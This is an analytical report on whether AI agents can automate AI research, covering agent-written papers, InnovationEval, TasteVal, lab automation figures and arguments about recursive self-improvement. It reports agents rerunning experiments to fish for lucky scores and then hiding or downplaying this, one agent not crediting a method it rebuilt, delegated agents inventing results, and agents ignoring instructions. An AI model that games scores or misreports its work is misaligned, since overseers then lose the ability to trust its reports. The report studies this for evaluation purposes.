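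The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for GPUs, and web access. It could check its remaining time and money, delegate work to other agents, and get reviews of its drafts from several AI tools.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Both rejected the agent's work.

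| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix a bug in the scaffold, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle themselves. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Africa and Nguyen also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the projects went wrong after that.

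### How the two projects went wrong

The agents settled on a direction too early. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours testing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small or artificial datasets, so a weak experiment could eliminate the best idea and leave the agent with a less interesting one.

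The TabPFN agent concluded from its failed attempts that signals from inside the network don't help detect a drop in accuracy. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since the agent had tried only a few signals, but he also wrote that, in his experience, the ones it tried don't work. The agent therefore seems to have been right about the signals it tested, and its mistake was to generalise from them.

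Both agents left most of their money unspent. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

That reviewer saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, it objected, as Africa later did, that the Personas agent had hand-picked traits that made its method look good. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

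Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. When the TabPFN agent couldn't build a good detector from the network's internal signals, it wrote a paper about why those signals don't help and spent ten rounds revising it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had failed. But the agent still had days left and could have launched a fresh agent with no memory of the failed attempts.

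The agents also ignored explicit instructions. Each could get one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available, but only one did. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions as the scaffold compressed old notes to fit the model's input limit.

### How much two rejected papers can show

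Two papers are a very small sample, and Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written them. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. Both co-wrote the study, and some of its core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which the study discloses as a potential bias. These biases could easily move a borderline score but are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, especially as the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

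The choice of model and scaffold may have mattered more. The scaffold bug reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and each reset erased some of what the agent had learned. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether another system would do better. That agent found a real dataset that had changed over time, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, before properly testing any solution at scale, and made no new contribution.

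A more important limit is that no human researcher was tested with the same six days. The original papers took months and used far more computing time. The results are evidence that these agents can't replace a research project lasting months, but not that they do worse than a good researcher would in a week. The human papers were submissions, so the conference might have rejected them too.

### Matching a published training method

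Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured research ability with InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to invent a post-training method as good as a recently published one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The agent must not have seen the published method, so the test only works with models whose training data predate its publication.

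The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a language model on its own mistakes. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, for example by writing a program.
2. A checker returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer.
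4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these better-informed ones.

Suppose the program crashes because it divides by the length of an empty list. After reading the error message, the model is less likely to divide straight away and more likely to check the list first. Training therefore changes the model's behaviour mainly at that point in the program. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, gives the whole answer a single score. When every attempt fails, SDPO can still learn from the error messages, but GRPO can't.

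Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from reruns that the researchers excluded. When they counted only the legitimate part and compared scores after similar training times, the figure was 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol already knew.

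Fable 5's method produced no improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. If that limit applied in this test, a version without it might have done better, so the result may be weak evidence of what Anthropic's models can do.

SDPO is also a demanding target. Epoch AI chose a method that worked, but many human projects to improve training produce little or nothing publishable. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good either. The test shows that the two agents didn't match a successful project. Comparing them with several human teams starting from the same baseline would show how far they are from an average project.

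### Reruns and misleading reports

When their ideas failed, both agents repeatedly trained nearly identical models, which raises the best score through luck alone. Both did this knowingly, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns briefly and for only some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out. Both reports also explained the new methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or came largely from earlier work.

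Owen and Bye argue that this makes agents less useful for research, because a person has to check everything. Checking does take work, but usually less than producing the result. Repeating each claimed gain with new random seeds would also have exposed most of this problem.

Agents in the shadow evaluations did the opposite, starting with attractive claims and withdrawing them when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In five cases an agent doing delegated work made up or misreported a result, but the main agent noticed each time. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a negative result honestly in the shadow evaluations but hid its reruns in InnovationEval, so the contrast can't simply be due to some models being more honest than others. The tasks may explain it, though there were very few runs. InnovationEval asked for a higher score, which an agent can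 get by luck, while an agent writing a paper could report a negative result as a finding.

### When the agent already knows the method

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. For these models, the test measured whether they could implement a known idea rather than invent one.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in InnovationEval by rebuilding part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. None of these agents matched the original result, including Fable 5, which was given the text of the SDPO paper.

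This suggests that a lack of ideas is only part of the problem. An agent that abandons SDPO after a few bad runs would also abandon a good idea of its own, much as the shadow-evaluation agents dropped their best hypotheses after weak tests. Details missing from the paper may also have contributed, as they did in the replication tests. Having a skilled person rebuild SDPO from the paper, with the same code and computing time, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the task.

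### Earlier tests with a fixed score

Other benchmarks also require new methods but score them automatically. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions. The best agent used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024 and closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is mainly of historical interest.

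ResearchGym, from early 2026, is closer to InnovationEval. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, agents must develop new methods for the problems in five recent papers. They get the data, the baselines and the test code, but not each paper's own method. Only one of 15 runs beat the baseline.

*MLR-Bench* is much broader, with 201 research tasks from conference workshops. This scale is possible because language models review the work, using detailed rubrics. Such reviews may not be enough. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected both weak papers but listed serious flaws next to minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. Because both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

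### Choosing experiments better than experts

The strongest evidence that agents can plan research comes from *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, who both also worked on PaperBench. *TasteVal* is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, independently of how well it writes code. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results.

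The eight tasks are secret, but the paper includes a similar one that the benchmark doesn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model then trains on this selection, and the score is the model's loss averaged equally over the nine languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so an equal share for each language would repeat the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether that much repetition helps, and which of the many spam pages and menus to remove.

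The researcher can use one H100 processor for 40 hours, spread over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits. The experts had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They sent their experiments to the same coding agent and could not use AI to plan them. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

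The main measure compares how much processor time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

The expert and the model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model ended with a lower score, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model made six attempts per task, and the overall figure is a geometric mean.

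| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' processor time, and the interval for its multiplier starts just above 1. Both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, so their figures cover the other seven. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies greatly between tasks.

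The comparison disadvantages the models by setting their average run against the best human attempt. The average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in pay. However, the experts had to work through a coding agent whose code they couldn't see, which may not suit people who normally write their own. Keeping the tasks secret prevents contamination but makes it hard for outsiders to check them.

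The separate coding agent doesn't seem to have distorted the models' results much. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent.

A high multiplier means that the model reached a given result quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the final result was good. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

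### What the models and experts tried

Opus 5.5 beat the experts without inventing anything. To check for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe with different settings. "Composed" ones combine published parts in a new way, and "modified" ones change the structure of a part. "Invented" ones contain a part that isn't in the literature.

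None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most in the better runs were composed.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the models' lack of new ideas doesn't put them behind people on these tasks. The reason may be that 40 hours on one processor leaves little time for an invention to improve the results. A language model classified the submissions and could have missed a small invention, but it would have had to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

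The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts behind the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. It also combined several training runs in one experiment and seldom stopped one early, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

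Making a model think more between experiments appears to help. One version of the scaffold made Claude Opus 5 write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The model then often predicted a numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would stop the run. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as it was without this requirement, but the gain could be chance because the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1. It also cost 53% more.

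Predicting results is useful because a researcher who knows what an experiment will show doesn't have to run it. In a separate test covering 1,173 experiments, models read each experiment's description and the earlier scores from the same run, then predicted the next score. The best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the highest that random variation allows.

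### Does a clear metric explain the difference?

Much of the difference between these results must come from the tasks, not just from the use of older models in some tests. Opus 4.8 wrote both of the rejected papers, yet its multiplier on *TasteVal* was 0.84, close to the best expert's level.

An obvious explanation is that *TasteVal* gives the agent a score and an open question doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four of their tasks by hiding the scoring method and the validation data. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts whose results set the standard had also seen the score, and their results might have dropped just as much without it.

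Models seem weak at judging research when there is no score to go by. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers supply the right answers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Judging short proposals is only a small part of planning research, but it is the part the agents in the shadow evaluations struggled with most, since they couldn't tell which of their ideas deserved more work.

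A clear metric also helped in an experiment on AI safety methods that Anthropic published in April 2026. A team of agents worked on training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, and a program scored each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison.

But a metric isn't enough, since InnovationEval's agents had scores to improve and still achieved little. ResearchGym and MLRC-Bench also scored their agents automatically.

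A better explanation may be how much the agent can gain from known methods. Each task in *TasteVal* starts from a deliberately weak solution, and the experts and the models both improved on it mainly by combining published techniques. InnovationEval starts from a strong method, and combining older techniques gave Sol only a small gain. In the speed-up tests, gains were also large on slow code and small on code that experts had already tuned. The explanation fits the shadow evaluations too, because a paper that only recombines known methods may not be original enough for a leading conference.

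The human comparisons also differ. *TasteVal* compares the models with people who had at most five days, while the other two studies compare them with finished research projects. METR's experts overtook the agents on RE-Bench when both had more time, so people might also do better on *TasteVal*'s tasks if they had a few months.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time. Starting *TasteVal*'s tasks from the best human solution instead of a weak one would be a fairly direct test. If Opus 5.5 still progressed as quickly as the experts, the strength of the starting point would not be the main obstacle.

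## How well do agents do the daily work of AI laboratories?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, double the rate in March. They monitor training runs well but usually fail at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Both companies calculated these figures from private records, and some measure only how active the agents are.

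### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. From March to October, the share of tasks they finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates differ widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the rates for technical questions and for environments, which OpenAI's summary omits.

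| Type of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that from August to October, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

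This may be partly because human time is a crude measure of difficulty. Three hours of monitoring a training run may be mostly waiting for something to go wrong, while three hours of work on serving code may involve changing several connected programs. Kernel benchmarks give agents one small function and a clear test, which may help explain why the 25% seems low compared with their results on GPU kernels.

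Agents can be useful on serving systems when the job is narrow. OpenAI describes an example in *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast*. When an alert shows that the service has slowed down, an agent investigates and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. After engineers deploy the fix, another agent checks whether the speed has recovered. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600, or about 35%, although some alerts may have had no real fault behind them. The agents also had a lot of help, including instructions that engineers had refined on past slowdowns and more than 30 diagnostic tools.

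### How OpenAI decides whether a task succeeded

Researchers' everyday requests usually don't come with hidden tests, as benchmark tasks do. OpenAI explained how it handled this for January to July in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. It had an agent classify each task as a success or a failure, measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The November figures probably come from a similar method, since OpenAI again calls them estimates.

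Leaving out uncertain cases could make the rates too high for research as a whole. Judging whether an analysis drew the right conclusion is much harder than checking whether a program ran, so the excluded tasks may include many open-ended ones. The classifier can also be wrong, especially if it relies on the agents' own checks, which were often too weak in DeployBench.

The two reports also seem to define success differently. The November rates cover tasks that agents completed on their own. The September report counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks with help allowed, and more than half of those successes needed help, they completed fewer than 30 alone. A rise from a September figure to a November one would therefore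 understate the improvement, so the two are best not compared directly.

OpenAI announced in the September report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so an agent that often needs help with a day's work could meet it.

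### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. The effect could be large. Suppose agents always succeed at 75% of monitoring tasks and technical questions, and at 20% of everything else. If the first group grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks they receive, their overall success rate goes from

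0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 20% = 25.5%

to

0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 20% = 42%

without any improvement in the agents.

There is some evidence of a shift like this. In the September report, OpenAI classified the text that agents had produced between January and August by type of work. Every category grew, and the company highlighted the increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates in November. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

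But the mix of tasks may also have become harder, in which case the rates would understate the improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks over time, and people tend to give harder work to a tool they have come to trust. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from changes in the tasks by giving its March and October agents the same sample of old tasks.

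### Code quality and research judgement

The researchers' accounts are less favourable than the success rates. According to TechRadar, agents still struggle with research judgement, software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results. They often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. Some researchers called the output "AI slop" and said it needed close review before being used at a larger scale. These accounts are consistent with the incomplete code in MLOps-Bench and the ideas that agents dropped too early in the shadow evaluations.

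Even so, OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer helped by a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another, OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

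If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would imply that agents multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If output were proportional to computing power, the second would imply a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. These are rough guesses about a hypothetical trade, and a team that loses 40% of its members usually loses less than 40% of its output, which would make the implied benefit smaller. But both figures are much lower than the productivity gains people claim when asked directly.

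### Who had the main ideas

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped to implement those ideas.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released on the same day as the November report. Its pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas for it in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

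This is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on a few people's memories of two releases a couple of months apart. It is also hard to tell who came up with an idea during a long conversation. But the second researcher gave a specific example, and suggesting a change that makes an idea work is a real contribution. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

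Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly by comparing the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions, according to gentic.news. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, and 64% of the time in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still considers people better at research taste, such as choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. These findings are compatible because it usually takes less time to find out whether a next step was good than whether a problem was worth choosing.

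### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains what the highest level would require. The last column shows the split in August, with the share for AL3 calculated by subtraction.

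| Level | Who does what | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People work without AI or with limited help from it | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Claude finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | 0% |

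The share at AL4 was under 1% in February. At this level, a person still decides whether a task is worth doing, describes it, supervises the work and usually has to finish some of it. "Leads" therefore describes how Claude carries out a task and doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction of Anthropic's research.

The scale doesn't specify how closely the person has to supervise. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, so people can't have read most of what they did. Automatic monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so these figures don't show how carefully researchers check the quality of the results.

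Claude did most of the rating. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI.
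4. A separate Claude model gave each kind of work an automation level.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that reads work records may also miss unrecorded work, such as two researchers deciding in conversation what to try.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much the work changed, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have raised many of them to AL4 at once. The shares at all six levels in both months would show whether this happened.

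### Why activity is a poor measure of progress

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Merged code has been added to the company's shared programs, so it has passed some kind of check. But the share doesn't show how much work Claude has taken over from people. Claude's share would be 80% if programmers still wrote 100 lines a day, as they did before, and Claude added another 400.

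The extra code also has to go through review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

OpenAI's measures of activity have risen even faster. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, then $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The figure for the heaviest tenth of users was at least $23,000 in October. Between May and October, agents' daily running time per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a separate analysis by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

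An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours solving a hard problem. The agents in DeployBench used more text when they failed than when they succeeded. Spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research, but it has similar problems. Each of the near-identical reruns in InnovationEval, for instance, would count as an experiment. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active researcher had reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. An anonymous commenter (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) reads the November charts as showing that this number has since almost levelled off, although token use has risen about tenfold since July. If that is right, a shortage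 of processors may be the reason, because agents can write more experiments than the company can run.

Total processor use can also stay about the same while the research it supports changes. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, its most advanced model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other work onto the free processors, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use barely changed.

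Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how code output relates to research progress. The discussion of his model includes a limiting case in which researchers spend half their time coding, and every unit of progress needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding becomes instant, they can at most double their rate of progress, which requires only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much, each unit of progress now takes four times as much code as before. The agents may be writing longer programs, or researchers may be testing ideas that they would once have dismissed. The model is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Real projects are also more flexible than this case assumes, because extra code can sometimes replace other work.

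### Measures of the models themselves

A company has to measure its progress by the models its research produces. OpenAI's index of benchmark scores has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index. The difference is only 17%, and TechRadar notes that the two indexes combine different tests. Epoch AI's period also overlaps with OpenAI's, so the comparison can't measure how much OpenAI has sped up. Work done in September and October may also take months to appear in a model.

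In November, OpenAI also published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It equals e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.303 gives a perplexity of 10, the same as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is harder to game than a count of tokens or lines, because it falls only if the models predict text better. But a larger model or more training also lowers it, so it doesn't show how much agents contributed.

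### The nearest thing to an outside check

No outside organization has published a check of OpenAI's success rates or Anthropic's index. Checking them would require access to private code, chat messages and agents' records, which the companies treat as trade secrets. An outsider would also have to decide how to count a success or weigh one task against another, since there is no standard method.

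METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing whether Claude leads 26% of the work. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including lines of code, spending on agents and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. But it mainly studied how fast the models were improving, not whether the 26% figure was accurate.

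METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends on how the benchmarks are analysed; Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

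METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Staff said that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. That fits the automation index, on which most work is still at the "collaborates" level.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a review in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how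 hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Readers can't retrace most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods but applies less to the automation index. Anthropic could let outsiders rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks and publish only how often they agreed with Claude.

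## What do the results imply for using language models to build their successors?

Language models already speed up the development of their successors, but available estimates suggest this process can't yet keep accelerating by itself. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In an economic model from September, the feedback from better models to faster research has a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself. That figure is very uncertain and probably rising.

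### The argument for fast self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some people use the term for any feedback of this kind, METR (2026) notes, while others reserve it for growth that keeps getting faster or for development without people. The argument that it could happen quickly has four premises:

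1. AI research is largely engineering.
2. Agents do engineering well.
3. They are improving quickly.
4. Better models can do more of the work, so each generation brings the next one sooner.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, made a version of this argument in February in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Ball, 2026). He describes AI research as work like optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, much of which is software engineering. He adds that models are reaching high levels of human competence and that company leaders are serious about automating research. He concludes that some form of automated research will arrive soon, but leaves open whether it will speed up familiar progress or change the field fundamentally.

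In May, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

Both dates concern what AI will be able to do without people, and neither implies how quickly it will do it. A system could build its successor unaided and still take a year.

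### How well the premises hold up

The first premise may be roughly right about what the staff do, but research also uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Engineering also isn't enough without good ideas, and InnovationEval's agents couldn't match a published training method even with thousands of hours of processor time.

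Whether the second premise holds depends on the length and type of task. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that earlier in the year they completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that in July they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on three-hour tasks. The models and tasks differ, but the twelvefold gap in task length suggests that benchmark results overstate how well agents do everyday research.

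The third premise has the best support, from OpenAI's doubled success rate between March and October to the rapid gains on *TasteVal*.

The fourth is the hardest to test. In the OpenAI data that Naam discusses, agents' activity has so far grown much more than the research it is supposed to produce. Researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before and engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher was only 1.6 times the 2025 average. However, the experiments may have become more informative, and nobody knows how many the same researchers would have run with older models.

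### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law applies to automation as well as to faster training code. The table shows the overall speedup when agents speed up a share of the work and the rest takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

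If agents can speed up only 80% of the work, the whole job can go at most five times as fast, even if they do that 80% instantly.

The law is also a reason to expect a sudden acceleration later. Raising the share from 80% to 95% quadruples the limit from 5 to 20, because the work outside that share, which sets the limit, falls from 20% to 5%. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then much larger ones as agents take over the last few tasks.

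### When agents often fail

A second calculation shows how much time an unreliable agent saves. Suppose a task would take a person four hours, checking the agent's work takes one hour, and the person redoes every failure by hand. With a success rate of 46%, the average time is

1 + (1 − 0.46) × 4 = 3.16 hours

which saves 0.84 hours per task. With a success rate of 25%, which was OpenAI's figure for serving code, the average is 1 + 0.75 × 4, or exactly four hours, and the agent saves nothing.

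The agent saves time only if its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the task would take by hand. If checking took two hours instead of one, an agent with a 46% success rate would add about ten minutes per task on average. In the original example, even a perfect agent would make the work only four times as fast, because the hour of checking would remain.

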